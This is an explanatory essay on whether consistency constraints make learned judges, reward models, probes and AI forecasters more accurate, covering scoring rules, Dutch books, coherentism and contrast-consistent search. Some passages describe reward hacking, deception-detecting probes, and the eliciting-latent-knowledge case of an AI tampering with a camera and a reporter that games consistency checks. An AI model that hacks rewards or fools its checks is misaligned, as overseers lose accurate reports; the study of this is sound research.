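# Whether consistency constraints make learned evaluators and judges more reliable

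## What it means for a learned judge to be consistent and to be right

A learned judge is a trained model whose output people or programs treat as a verdict on something else, such as whether an answer is correct, which of two essays is better, or how likely an event is. AI developers use such judges because human graders are slow and expensive, and because some answers are now too hard for humans to check. Learned judges also contradict themselves. A model may call answer A better than answer B, then prefer B when their order is swapped. People can detect this kind of contradiction without knowing which answer is better, so one proposed remedy is to penalise the judge during training until the contradictions stop. Whether this makes the judge more accurate depends on what kind of error it was making.

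### Kinds of judge and their uses

A reward model takes a question and an answer and returns a number. Developers commonly train it on pairs of answers that human labellers have compared. In the standard recipe, which Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) survey in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, training minimises

−log σ(R(x, y⁺) − R(x, y⁻)),

where R is the model's score, x the question, y⁺ the answer the labeller preferred, y⁻ the one the labeller rejected, and σ the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the gap between the two scores enters the formula. The model learns to put the preferred answer higher, and how high is arbitrary.

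A language-model judge is an ordinary chat model instructed to grade answers. It can score one answer at a time or pick the better of two. *JudgeBench* (Tan, Zhuang and colleagues, 2025) lists three uses for such a judge: ranking models on benchmarks, supplying reward while another model trains, and choosing the best of several candidate answers. The same judge often serves more than one of these purposes. For example, *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues at Meta, 2026) uses judges with written marking criteria both to evaluate answers and to supply reward in fine-tuning.

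A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations (the numbers the network computes on the way to its output) instead of its text. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) describes probes trained on short true and false statements, such as "The blue whale is the largest mammal on Earth", and tested on ten datasets of honest and deceptive model responses. A Google team has added probes to production versions of the company's Gemini models, according to the acknowledgements in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026).

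An AI forecaster is a language model that gives a probability for a future event. Its forecast can eventually be checked against the outcome, but sometimes the outcome comes years too late to use in training.

### Being right

Ground truth is the correct verdict, known independently of the judge, and accuracy is how often, or how closely, the judge's verdicts match it. Ground truth is hard to obtain. Tan and colleagues started with exam, reasoning, mathematics and coding questions that had checkable answers, sampled several responses to each from one model (GPT-4o), and kept only the questions with both right and wrong responses. This gave 350 pairs, each with one correct and one incorrect answer in much the same style. They avoided using human votes as the standard because, on hard problems, people tend to favour the answer that looks more plausible or is longer.

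A judge's score depends a good deal on the standard it is measured against. In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 language-model judges in the spring of 2026, with the models' built-in reasoning switched off. On JudgeBench, the best judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched the correct answer 96% of the time and the weakest 65%, where random guessing would get 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Llama 3.3 70B were thirty points apart on JudgeBench but within a point of each other, at 85% and 84%, on MT-Bench, an older benchmark that takes human preference as its standard.

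A judge that gives probabilities can also be calibrated, which means that about 70% of the claims to which it gives 70% turn out to be true, and likewise for other probabilities. Calibration alone is easy to achieve. A forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated, but the forecast is the same on wet days and dry ones. Proper scoring rules grade a probability against the outcome so that honest reporting earns the best expected score. They reward both calibration and the ability to tell wet days from dry ones.

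### Being consistent

A consistency constraint is a rule that answers to related questions must satisfy together. Four come up again and again.

The negation constraint requires the probabilities of a claim and its denial to sum to one. If a forecaster gives 70% to "the bill will pass this year" and 45% to "the bill will not pass this year", the total is 115%. At least one of the two probabilities is wrong, but the total doesn't show which.

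A judge should give the same verdict on a question and on a paraphrase of it. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked seven language models whether scientific claims went beyond their evidence. Changing only the register of a sentence flipped about 5% of verdicts, and reordering its clauses flipped about 8%.

A judge should prefer the same answer when two answers swap places. Judges break this constraint most visibly. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (2026) reports that four judges of summaries changed their preference on 24% to 53% of pairs when they had to choose a winner. Norman and colleagues found lower rates, with a median of 9% on MT-Bench and 17% on JudgeBench, so the rate depends on the task as well as the model.

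Transitivity requires a judge that ranks A above B and B above C to rank A above C. Outright cycles seem to be rare. Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, tested six judges on two collections of texts and found none. But in 4% to 29% of triples, depending on the judge, the judge could not separate A from B, or B from C, yet put A and C in a definite order. These cases are arguably not errors, because two small differences can add up to one the judge can detect.

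All four checks run without ground truth, which is why they appeal most where nobody has any.

### The error that varies and the error that does not

Suppose a judge scores the same question under many wordings. Call the correct score t. The judge's score under wording w is then

s(w) = t + b + e(w),

where b is the judge's average error on that question over all the wordings, and e(w) is whatever remains, which averages out to zero. The judge's mean squared error is b² plus the variance of e. A consistency check compares two wordings, and when one score is subtracted from the other, t and b both drop out. Only e(w₁) − e(w₂) is left. The part b is the shared error, and it can be as large as one likes while the judge passes every check. Averaging the scores over many wordings does not help with it either, since that removes e and leaves b where it was.

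A judge can be consistent without being accurate. For example, a judge that always picks the longer of two answers gives the same verdict when they are swapped, assuming no two answers have the same length. Its rankings are also transitive, because if A is longer than B and B is longer than C, then A is longer than C. But if the longer answer is better in 60% of pairs, this judge is only 60% accurate. A second judge might be right 80% of the time in either order, with independent errors in the two orders. It repeats its verdict when it is right twice or wrong twice, which happens in 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of pairs. It contradicts itself on the other 32%, so anyone choosing between the two judges by consistency would choose the less accurate one. Tan and colleagues count a pair of contradictory verdicts as a mistake when they score a judge. Under that rule the second judge scores 64% and the length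 judge 60%, which reduces the difference between them from 20 percentage points to 4.

The 60% figure is plausible. The designers of RewardBench, a widely used test of reward models, intended the chosen answers to be no longer than the rejected ones, so that a model would not score well just by preferring longer answers. Chen and colleagues found that the chosen answer is still longer in 40.3% of the released pairs, and that always picking the shorter answer is right on the other 59.7%.

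Reward models, like the toy judge, are consistent. A reward model scores each answer separately, so the order of the answers cannot affect the comparison, and its rankings are transitive. The five reward models that Tan and colleagues (2025) tested still scored only 59% to 64% on JudgeBench.

Whether an error counts as shared depends on which wordings one compares. Norman and colleagues asked each judge the same question several times, and the answers from Qwen 3 8B, a small model, were almost perfectly consistent (a coefficient of 0.992, where 1 is complete agreement). But the model also chose the answer in one of the two positions about 69% of the time, a bias that shows up only when the order of the answers is swapped. Adding more checks therefore exposes some shared errors, but any list of checks can still miss others.

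A judge can also pass every paraphrase check by returning the same verdict whatever it reads. Chen and colleagues therefore added edits that *should* change the verdict, such as deleting a hedge or widening the population a claim covers, and had human annotators decide whether the meaning had changed. The judges were set to hold steady on at least 90% of harmless edits. On average, they held steady on 94.5% of those and responded to only 32% of the meaningful ones. The test covers one narrow skill, spotting overclaiming, and most of the judges were small or inexpensive models, so the 32% may not carry over to other tasks or stronger judges. Still, the asymmetry is what one would expect if people test and tune judges mainly for stability.

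Probes can also share errors. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) describes probes trained only on situations in which a model is supposed to answer truthfully. In those situations the true answer is always the one the task calls for, so the training data does not determine which of the two the probe follows. In a controlled game where the model was supposed to deceive, these probes ranked true and false answers almost exactly backwards, while probes trained on both kinds of situation separated them perfectly.

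Using a panel of judges does not necessarily help either. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a small study of European Court of Human Rights cases, three language-model judges agreed with one another far more than three human annotators did (0.41 against 0.09, where 0 is chance). Yet each model's scores correlated only weakly with the average human score, at 0.16 to 0.33. This evidence is suggestive at best, because the human annotators barely agreed with one another, which makes their average a poor stand-in for ground truth.

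### Training a model against a judge

So far the answers have stood still. In reinforcement learning they do not. The model in training, which researchers call the policy, writes an answer; the judge scores it; the training algorithm then adjusts the policy so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Over many rounds this pushes up

E[R(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

the judge's average score for the policy's answers, minus a penalty (with weight β) for how far the policy π has drifted from the reference model π_ref, usually the model it started as. Ground truth appears nowhere in the expression. If the judge makes mistakes, the policy can gain score by exploiting them instead of doing the task better, and this is reward hacking. Against the length judge, padding is enough. Liu and colleagues collect real cases, among them policies that stretched their answers and policies that filled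 mathematical solutions with correct but needless steps. The two kinds of error behave differently here. Error that changes with the wording acts on the policy roughly as noise, and much of it averages out over thousands of samples, whereas a shared error pushes in the same direction every time.

### Two claims that are easy to confuse

Arguments for consistency training tend to conflate the claim that inconsistency shows that a judge is bad with the claim that training the judge to be consistent makes it good.

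There is decent evidence for the claim about detection, at least for single verdicts. *Will the Judge Flip?* (Shaik, Villuri and Doboli, 2026) tested four small open models on 534 JudgeBench pairs, with each pair shown in both orders. Verdicts that stayed the same after the swap were right 60% to 69% of the time, depending on the model. When the verdict flipped, the one from the original order was right 47% to 51% of the time, which is close to automatic because two opposite verdicts on the same pair always average 50%. The accuracy of the stable verdicts is more informative because it is so low. One of the models, Qwen3-4B, flipped on 31% of pairs. If it had no error shared between the two orders, it would always find the right answer on some pairs and toss a fresh coin in each order on the rest. To flip that often, it would have to toss on 63% of pairs, and its stable verdicts would then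 be right 77% of the time. None of the four models exceeded 69%, so Qwen3-4B must repeat some mistakes in both orders for reasons other than chance.

Consistency is less useful for comparing whole judges. Brocai and Becker had six judges rank school reading passages and student essays, and compared the rankings with human ones. A judge's overall consistency under order swaps correlated with the accuracy of its ranking at 0.56, but with only twelve data points they could not distinguish this from chance. In the most extreme case, Gemma-3-4B kept its verdict for 22% of the reading-passage pairs and GPT-5.4-nano for 78%, yet their rankings were about equally good (correlations of 0.68 and 0.69 with the teachers' ranking). This is because flips cluster on pairs of nearly equal quality, where a mistake barely changes the ranking. Consistency on pairs that humans rank far apart correlated with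 accuracy much more strongly, at 0.90, but identifying those pairs requires labels in the form of human rankings.

Reliability statistics borrowed from educational testing cannot replace labels either. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against ten-point checklists. A standard coefficient of internal consistency was 0.522 for the judge's marks, about 5% of which were wrong, and 0.523 for the correct marks. In simulation, Zhu raised the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68 by changing only how much the answers differed in quality, while keeping the judge's error rate constant.

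The claim that consistency training makes a judge more reliable needs further support, because a consistency penalty doesn't depend on whether a contradiction is resolved correctly. For example, the judge that is right 80% of the time and flips on 32% of pairs is right in both orders on 64% of pairs and wrong in both on 4%. Suppose training removes every flip, which brings the penalty to zero, and leaves the other verdicts unchanged. Accuracy rises to 96% if all the flipped pairs settle on the right answer, stays at 80% if they settle at random, and falls to 64% if they all settle on the wrong answer.

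## Scoring a probability forecast: proper rules and penalties for contradiction

A scoring rule, unlike a consistency penalty, depends on the right answer. The scores below are losses, so lower is better. Statisticians developed most of the theory of scoring rules for human forecasters, but the same formulas apply to a learned judge that outputs probabilities, such as a 70% chance that an answer is correct.

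### The Brier and logarithmic scores

The Brier score, which Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, with the outcome coded as 1 for true and 0 for false. The loss for a forecast of q is (1 − q)² if the claim is true and q² if it is false. Under the logarithmic score, the loss is −ln q if the claim is true and −ln(1 − q) if it is false. The two scores differ most for forecasts near 0 or 1. The Brier loss on one claim never exceeds 1, whereas the logarithmic loss is infinite when something happens that the forecaster gave zero probability.

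Both are strictly proper, which means that reporting the real probability has a better expected score than reporting anything else. For the Brier score the proof takes two lines. Suppose the claim is true with probability p and the forecaster reports q. The expected loss is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p − 2pq + q²
= p(1 − p) + (p − q)².

The forecaster cannot change p(1 − p). The other term, (p − q)², is the expected penalty for misreporting, and it is zero only when q = p. For the logarithmic score, the corresponding penalty is p ln(p/q) + (1 − p) ln((1 − p)/(1 − q)), which is also zero only when q = p.

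Small changes can make a proper scoring rule improper. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, give the example of a forecaster who believes a claim has probability 0.6. Under the Brier score, reporting 0.6 has an expected loss of 0.24, and reporting 0.65 has an expected loss of 0.2425. If the rule uses the absolute difference between the report and the outcome instead of the squared difference, the expected loss is 0.48 for the honest report and 0.47 for 0.65. It keeps falling as the report rises, reaching 0.40 at 1, so the forecaster does best by claiming certainty. Sempere and Lawsen (2021), in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, proved that the rule on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site, was also improper. In some situations, a forecaster with correct beliefs could expect a better score by entering a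 probability much higher than the one they believed.

A proper rule encourages honest reports on each question, but forecasters who can choose their questions can still improve their average score by picking easy ones. This is because the unavoidable part of the Brier loss, p(1 − p), is largest for toss-ups. Sempere and Lawsen show that someone with an average Brier loss of 0.16 should skip every question whose probability lies between 0.2 and 0.8, even when they know that probability exactly. Two judges' Brier scores are therefore comparable only if both answered the same questions.

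For a person who wants a good score, "the real probability" is the one they believe and report, which may be badly wrong. When a proper score is used as a reward to train a model, p is instead the frequency with which claims that look the same to the judge turn out to be true. A judge that cannot tell good proofs from bad ones will learn to report the overall share of good proofs.

### The negation penalty

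Compare the usual penalty for breaking the negation constraint:

(q(P) + q(not-P) − 1)².

The contradiction penalty depends on neither the outcome nor p, the probability that P is true. It is zero whenever q(P) and q(not-P) sum to 1. If P has a 90% chance of being true, a judge that answers 0.9 for P and 0.1 for not-P has zero penalty, and so does one that answers 0.1 and 0.9. Their expected Brier losses, added over the two questions, are 0.18 and 1.46 respectively.

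If training on the penalty could adjust the judge's answers for P and not-P directly, it would move both by the same amount in the same direction, because that is the quickest way to make them sum to one. Answers of 0.9 and 0.4, for example, would become 0.75 and 0.25. The gap between them, which reflects the judge's opinion about P, would stay the same. In a neural network the two answers share weights, so the gap may drift in practice, but nothing in the penalty moves it toward the truth.

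### Dutch books

Consistency alone carries no information about p, but a betting argument gives one reason to expect it to help. Frank Ramsey, a British philosopher, suggested the argument in the 1920s, and the Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti developed it. It treats a probability as a price, so someone who gives P a probability of 0.6 should be willing to pay 60 cents for a ticket worth a dollar if P is true. If they also give not-P a probability of 0.6, a bookmaker can sell them both tickets for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so they lose 20 cents whether or not P is true. If the two probabilities summed to less than one, the bookmaker would buy the tickets from them instead.

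A Dutch book is a set of bets that guarantees one side a loss. De Finetti called probabilities coherent if nobody can make a Dutch book against them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dutch Book Arguments* explains, anyone whose betting prices break the laws of probability is open to a Dutch book, and a converse theorem from 1955 shows that anyone whose prices obey them is safe, at least when the number of bets is finite. Researchers now use a version of this idea to measure an AI forecaster's inconsistency by how much a trader could be sure of winning from it.

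The argument has well-known weaknesses. An incoherent bettor can avoid the loss by declining the bets. The bookmaker might also take the wrong side and give the bettor a sure gain of 20 cents, which the philosopher Alan Hájek called a "Czech Book". His repair is to assume that people accept favourable bets as well as fair ones. A more basic limitation for evaluating judges is that someone who gives 0.99 to a false claim and 0.01 to its denial is immune to Dutch books, yet would pay 99 cents for a worthless ticket.

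According to Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane in *Proper Scoring Rules, Dominated Forecasts, and Coherence*, de Finetti disliked that a forecaster might adjust the announced prices after guessing which side the opponent would take. He therefore replaced the opponent with a squared-error loss, now known as the Brier score. This led to a second argument for coherence, based on accuracy.

### The dominance theorem

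The same forecasts, 0.6 for P and 0.6 for not-P, have Brier losses of 0.16 and 0.36 if P is true, and 0.36 and 0.16 if P is false. The total is 0.52 either way. Moving both forecasts to 0.5 lowers the total to 0.25 + 0.25 = 0.50, whether or not P is true. So the forecaster could have done better without learning anything about P. The second pair of forecasts dominates the first, meaning that it has a lower loss in every possible outcome.

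This also applies to constraints other than negation. Predd and colleagues describe a forecaster who gives 0.95 to an event E and 0.55 to an event F, although E cannot happen without F. The forecaster's total loss is 0.205 if both events happen, 1.105 if only F does, and 1.205 if neither does. A rival who gives 0.6 to E and 0.9 to F has a smaller loss in all three cases: 0.17, 0.37 and 1.17.

The general theorem is that every incoherent forecast has a coherent one that dominates it, and no forecast dominates a coherent one. De Finetti proved this for the Brier score, and Predd and colleagues extended it to every continuous strictly proper rule. Schervish and colleagues show that under a discontinuous rule, an incoherent forecast may have no coherent one that dominates it. Predd's version assumes that the total score is the sum of separate scores for each question, but as *Necessary and Sufficient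 Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* (2021) notes, later proofs don't need that assumption. Philosophers became interested when James Joyce argued in 1998 that a concern for accuracy alone, with no money at stake, gives people a reason to obey the laws of probability.

This is the best theoretical case for enforcing consistency in a learned judge. If the judge's probabilities contradict one another, some adjustment to them is certain to lower its total loss, and we can find that adjustment without labels.

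### How much the theorem guarantees

The guaranteed gain is usually small because it equals the squared distance the forecast is moved. The two forecasts can be plotted as a point on a square, with q(P) on one axis and q(not-P) on the other. The truth is at the corner (1, 0) if P is true and at (0, 1) if P is false. The total Brier loss is the squared distance from the forecast to the true corner. Coherent forecasts lie on the diagonal between these two corners. Moving an incoherent forecast to the nearest point on the diagonal means moving it at a right angle to the diagonal, so by Pythagoras its squared distance to either corner falls by exactly the squared distance moved. In the example, both forecasts moved by 0.1, so the gain is 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02, which is the difference between 0.52 and 0.50.

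The same reasoning splits the whole loss into two parts. Let d be the amount by which the two forecasts overshoot or undershoot a sum of one, let t be the outcome, and let c be the average of q(P) and 1 − q(not-P), the judge's two estimates of the same thing. Then

total Brier loss = d²/2 + 2(c − t)².

The repair removes the first part, which is half the negation penalty, but doesn't change the second, which is the error of the averaged answer. The two parts are the varying error and the shared error again, with a claim and its denial as the two wordings.

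The first part is at most 0.5, and it reaches 0.5 only when a judge is certain that P and not-P are both true or certain that both are false. The second part can be as large as 2. A judge that gives 0.99 to P and 0.01 to not-P is coherent, but it loses 1.96 if P is false, while the incoherent judge that gave 0.6 to both loses 0.52. This is consistent with the theorem, because the confident judge loses only 0.0002 if P is true. No other forecast beats a coherent one in *every* outcome, but a coherent forecast can still score very badly in the outcome that occurs.

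For larger sets of related questions, the gain is *at least* the squared distance to the nearest coherent forecast. Predd and colleagues prove the corresponding inequality for other proper rules, each with its own measure of distance.

The guarantee also applies only to the total loss across the questions, so the loss on a single question can rise. If P is true, moving the forecasts for P and not-P from 0.6 each to 0.5 each lowers the loss on not-P from 0.36 to 0.25 but raises the loss on P from 0.16 to 0.25. Someone who uses only the judge's answer to P is therefore worse off after the repair.

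The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Utility Arguments for Epistemic Norms* (2011) describes an objection to the accuracy argument that Kenny Easwaran and Branden Fitelson based on a similar point. A forecaster knows that a trick coin lands heads 70% of the time. They give heads 0.7 but carelessly give tails 0.6. Every forecast that dominates theirs under the Brier score changes the 0.7, the one number they had good evidence for. The nearest coherent forecast, 0.55 for heads and 0.45 for tails, is one of these. The sensible correction is to keep 0.7 and lower tails to 0.3, but this does not dominate the original, because it does worse if the coin lands tails. Over many tosses, the average Brier penalty is 0.51 for the original forecast, 0.465 for the nearest coherent forecast and 0.42 for the sensible correction. Joyce and Richard Pettigrew have replied on behalf of the accuracy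 argument. Whoever is right about rationality, a judge has to know which of its answers to trust in order to choose the better correction, and it cannot tell that from the contradiction.

The size and direction of a safe repair can depend on the scoring rule. Suppose a judge gives 0.99 to P and 0.5 to not-P. The nearest coherent probability for P is 0.745 under the Brier score and about 0.91 under the logarithmic score, where the step from 0.99 to 0.91 is large. Moving to 0.91 for P and 0.09 for not-P improves the judge's logarithmic score whether or not P is true, but if P is false, it raises the judge's Brier loss from 1.23 to 1.65.

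The theorem also assumes that the forecast has no effect on the outcome. The same encyclopedia entry describes a mind-reader who controls whether P is true, and makes it true for anyone who gives exactly 0.8 to P and 0.1 to not-P. For anyone else, the mind-reader picks whichever outcome gives their forecast for P the worse score. The incoherent forecaster receives a penalty of 0.05, while every coherent one receives at least 0.5. A judge whose scores train another model is in a loosely similar position, since its verdicts influence which answers it judges next.

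### Wrong answers that pass

Different constraints rule out different mistakes. The table lists five imaginary judges and four checks. The conjunction check requires "A and B" to be no more probable than A. The conditional check requires the probability of "A and B" to equal the probability of A times the probability of B given A. The last column gives the Brier loss on a simple claim such as A.

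| Judge | Negation | Paraphrase | Conjunction | Conditional | Brier loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers 0.5 to everything | pass | pass | pass | fail | 0.25 |
| Reverses every truth value | pass | pass | fail | fail | 1 |
| Treats simple claims as independent fair coins | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0.25 |
| Reverses simple claims, then reasons correctly | pass | pass | pass | pass | 1 |
| Is always right | pass | pass | pass | pass | 0 |

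The judge that answers 0.5 to everything fails the conditional check because 0.5 × 0.5 is 0.25, not 0.5. The judge that reverses every truth value fails the conjunction check when A is true and B is false, because it gives A a probability of 0 and "A and B", which is false, a probability of 1. It passes when A and B are both true or both false, so the check detects the reversal only on pairs with one true and one false statement.

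Both judges can avoid the penalty for contradiction with a small change. The first can treat the simple claims as independent, give each a probability of 0.5, and calculate the rest, giving 0.25 to "A and B". The second can get only the simple claims backwards and derive the rest correctly from them. Its answers then describe a possible world, so no rule of logic or probability excludes them. Ten unrelated claims can be marked true or false in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways, all coherent but only one correct. Extra consistency checks on the same ten claims can force a judge to choose one of these assignments or spread its probability over them, but they cannot favour the correct one.

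Real questions are usually more connected than this. If a judge is already right about most claims in a tightly linked set, checking for coherence can expose the few it has wrong. This improvement depends on the judge's existing accuracy, which the constraints extend from one claim to another.

### Consistency by committing to nothing

Some real models also avoid contradiction by not committing to answers. In *Coherence Under Commitment*, Mohammad and Hasan (2026) gave small open models 204 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion. They asked each model whether the premises entailed the conclusion and, separately, whether they entailed its negation, and recorded the probability of "yes" for each question. They counted a contradiction only when the two probabilities summed to more than one, and measured its size by the excess. They counted a model as committed to an answer if one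 probability was at least 0.6 and exceeded the other by at least 0.1.

Of the four models in the main test, Qwen2.5-3B contradicted itself least, with an average excess of 0.025, but it committed on only 7.4% of the problems, about 15 of the 204. Its two "yes" probabilities summed to 0.115 on average, so it mostly answered no to both questions. TinyLlama-1.1B committed on 79% of the problems and contradicted itself on every one, with an average sum of 1.70. When it committed, it was right 35% of the time. Ranking the models by contradictions alone would put Qwen2.5-3B first, even though Phi-2 was the most accurate overall, at 44%. Phi-2 contradicted itself on 79% of the problems.

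Answering no twice is sometimes correct, because premises can leave a conclusion open, so the measure ignores sums below one. But Qwen2.5-3B declined to commit at nearly the same rate whether the conclusion was true, false or open, so it was not picking out the open cases. Mohammad and Hasan warn that if training penalises contradictions but not low coverage, larger models may learn to hedge. This is a conjecture, since they did not train any models, but a comparison within one family gives it some support. The 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 committed on 31% of the problems, four times as often as the 3-billion version, with almost the same overall accuracy. All the models are small and old by the standards of late 2026, and the experiment is best read as proof that the failure can occur.

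The squared negation penalty would have partly prevented this. If the question is whether a claim is *true*, the probabilities of the claim and its negation should sum to one, so a judge that gives 0.06 to both is penalized. But the judge can avoid the penalty by giving 0.5 to both. Mohammad and Hasan define commitment as the sum of the two probabilities, so this answer gets a respectable commitment score, although their 0.6 threshold does identify it as uncommitted. Under the Brier score, the answer gets a penalty of 0.25 per question, and a judge with any real information about the claims can get a lower one.

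### Whether agreement is evidence of truth

Philosophers have long argued over whether the coherence of a set of beliefs is a reason to think it true. In this debate, coherence usually means that each belief makes the others more likely, which is a stricter requirement than obeying the laws of probability. Erik Olsson, who is a party to the dispute, sets out its history in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification*. The traditional objection to coherentism is that any coherent system of beliefs could be contradicted by another that is equally coherent, as the 1,024 answer sheets show on a small scale.

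The best argument on the other side is the American philosopher C. I. Lewis's point, made in 1946, that when several unreliable witnesses independently tell the same story, the story can become very probable, because there are so many different false stories they could have told. Suppose any of a hundred people could have committed a crime, and all are equally likely at the start. Each witness names the culprit 10% of the time and otherwise names one of the other 99 at random. If one witness names John, the probability that John did it rises from 1% to 10%. It rises to 55% if a second witness independently names him, and to 93% if a third does.

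Lewis held that each witness needs at least a little credibility to begin with. Laurence BonJour, in 1985, thought this unnecessary: if the witnesses are truly independent, enough agreement leaves truth-telling as the only explanation. Michael Huemer in 1997, and Olsson more generally in 2002, showed that under the standard definitions Lewis was right. The odds that John did it, after two independent reports, are

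prior odds × L₁ × L₂,

where L is how many times more likely a witness is to name John if he did it than if he did not. For the witnesses above, L is 11. For witnesses who name people at random, L is 1, and multiplying by 1 any number of times changes nothing. If three of them happen to name John, the probability is still 1%.

Independence matters just as much. If the second witness only repeats what the first one said, the probability stays at 10%, however many more repeat it. A model's answers to several wordings of the same question fall somewhere between independent witnesses and copies, and they are closer to copies when more of the model's error is shared across wordings. A consistency penalty weakens the evidence that agreement provides, because it trains the answers to agree whether or not the claim is true.

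Huemer later changed his mind and argued for a different definition of independence, under which agreement between individually worthless witnesses can provide some evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that this saves coherentism by abandoning the definition that the rest of probability theory uses.

Peter Klein and Ted Warfield argued in 1994 that making a set of claims more coherent can make it less likely to be true. "Tweety is a bird" and "Tweety cannot fly" fit together poorly. Adding "Tweety is a penguin" makes the set much more coherent, but all three claims cannot be more likely to be true together than the first two. Luc Bovens and Olsson replied in 2002 that this overlooks the evidence for the added claim. If someone reports that Tweety is a penguin, the report is evidence too, and the three reported claims can be more probable after it than the first two were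 before it.

That reply was not enough to defend the general claim. In 2003 Bovens and Stephan Hartmann considered independent witnesses who are all partly and equally reliable. They found two sets of three claims where one set is more probable if the witnesses are fairly unreliable, and the other is more probable if they are more reliable. Any measure of coherence that depends only on the claims must rank the two sets the same way in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them. Olsson proved a similar result in 2005 by a different method. Critics question what these proofs hold fixed, and the debate is unsettled. Staffan Angere's simulations suggest that, by almost all the established measures, the more coherent set is usually also the more probable one. Olsson himself accepts that signs of incoherence are often a good reason to consider revising one's beliefs.

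## Contrast-consistent search: looking for truth in a model's activations

Consistency alone cannot show that a judge is reporting the truth. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) encountered this problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, where they asked how to make a model report what it knows when people cannot check the answer.

### Two reporters with the same training score

Their example is an AI that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor inside the AI forecasts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions, and the AI chooses actions whose forecast video looks good to people. Some of those actions might tamper with the camera so that the diamond appears safe while a thief takes it. To forecast the video correctly, the predictor must represent the tampering somehow. The developers therefore train a reporter, a model that reads the predictor's internal computation and answers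 questions such as "Is the diamond still there?"

People can only supply training answers for cases they understand, and two different kinds of reporter would do equally well on those. A *direct translator* converts what the predictor has computed into human terms. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video and outputs that. They disagree only in the cases that matter most, when the tampering is too well hidden for people to notice.

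As a remedy, Christiano and colleagues considered penalising inconsistencies across different inputs. Suppose an innocent-looking action X leads to tampering 49% of the time, while the vault actually stops the thief 1% of the time. After X, the diamond looks safe in about half of all cases. People don't know what X does and think tampering and a successful defence equally unlikely, at 1% each, so the human simulator splits the cases that look safe evenly between the two. It reports tampering in 25% of all cases and a successful defence in another 25%, but almost never both, although two independent events that common would coincide 6% of the time. A penalty on strange correlations would therefore favour the direct translator, whose answers don't show this pattern.

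Christiano and colleagues then describe how a bad reporter could pass the consistency checks. It could start from the human simulator's answers, search for correlations that the checks would detect, and adjust its answers until those correlations disappear. They suspect that some such strategy always exists, because otherwise the checks alone would determine the truth. Cheating may also take less computation than honesty, because the amount it needs depends mainly on how humans model the world, while an honest reporter has to translate a powerful predictor's model, which may be vastly larger. Christiano and colleagues call this argument far from watertight, and they leave open whether some check would make honesty take less computation. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexample doesn't establish how real networks usually behave.

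### How contrast-consistent search works

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye et al., 2022) approaches the problem experimentally. It introduces contrast-consistent search (CCS), which trains a probe on a language model's activations without any labels. The method rests on the hypothesis that few features of the activations are as consistent as truth, so a search for consistency would usually find truth.

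Contrast-consistent search starts with yes-or-no questions, such as "Are cats mammals?", and turns each into a contrast pair made up of the question followed by "Yes" and the same question followed by "No". One member of each pair is true and the other is false. Researchers run the model on both and record its activations at the last token.

The activations also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". A probe that gave 1 to every "Yes" and 0 to every "No" would be perfectly consistent but wouldn't show which answer is true. To prevent this, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "Yes" activation from all the "Yes" activations, and do the same for "No".

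The probe converts each normalised activation φ into a probability, p = σ(θ·φ + b), where σ is the logistic function and training adjusts the weights θ and the constant b. Let p⁺ be the probability that the "Yes" text is true and p⁻ the probability that the "No" text is true. The loss for each pair is

(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)².

The first term is the negation penalty, which is zero if the probe outputs 0.5 for every text. The second term, which Burns and colleagues call the confidence loss, is 0.25 in that case. The confidence loss would not be enough alone either, since it is zero if the probe outputs 0 for both texts. The sum is zero only when one probability is 1 and the other is 0.

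The confidence term rules out answering 0.5 to both a claim and its negation, which is consistent but uninformative. Unlike a proper scoring rule, however, it doesn't favor honest probabilities. If the evidence supports a probability of 0.7 for the claim, the honest answers of 0.7 and 0.3 incur a loss of 0.09, while answers of 1 and 0, or 0 and 1, incur none.

CCS answers a question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻ and checking whether the result is above 0.5. But the loss stays the same if p⁺ and p⁻ are swapped, so training cannot determine whether a high number means "true" or "false". Burns and colleagues scored each probe under both interpretations on the test questions and reported the higher accuracy. This uses labels, but only to choose between the two interpretations. It also means no probe can score below 50%, and random guessing on 400 questions would average about 52%. Burns and colleagues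 suggest that checks on conjunctions could identify the right interpretation without labels.

### What it achieved

Burns and colleagues tested six language models on ten datasets, covering areas such as film reviews, news and common sense. They left T0 out of the averages because it had already trained on nine of the datasets. CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy on the other five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and adjusting the results so that they chose each answer equally often. A probe trained on the correct labels reached 83.7%, so CCS closed about a quarter of the gap between direct questioning and the trained probe. Its accuracy also varied less with the wording of the prompt than that of direct questioning.

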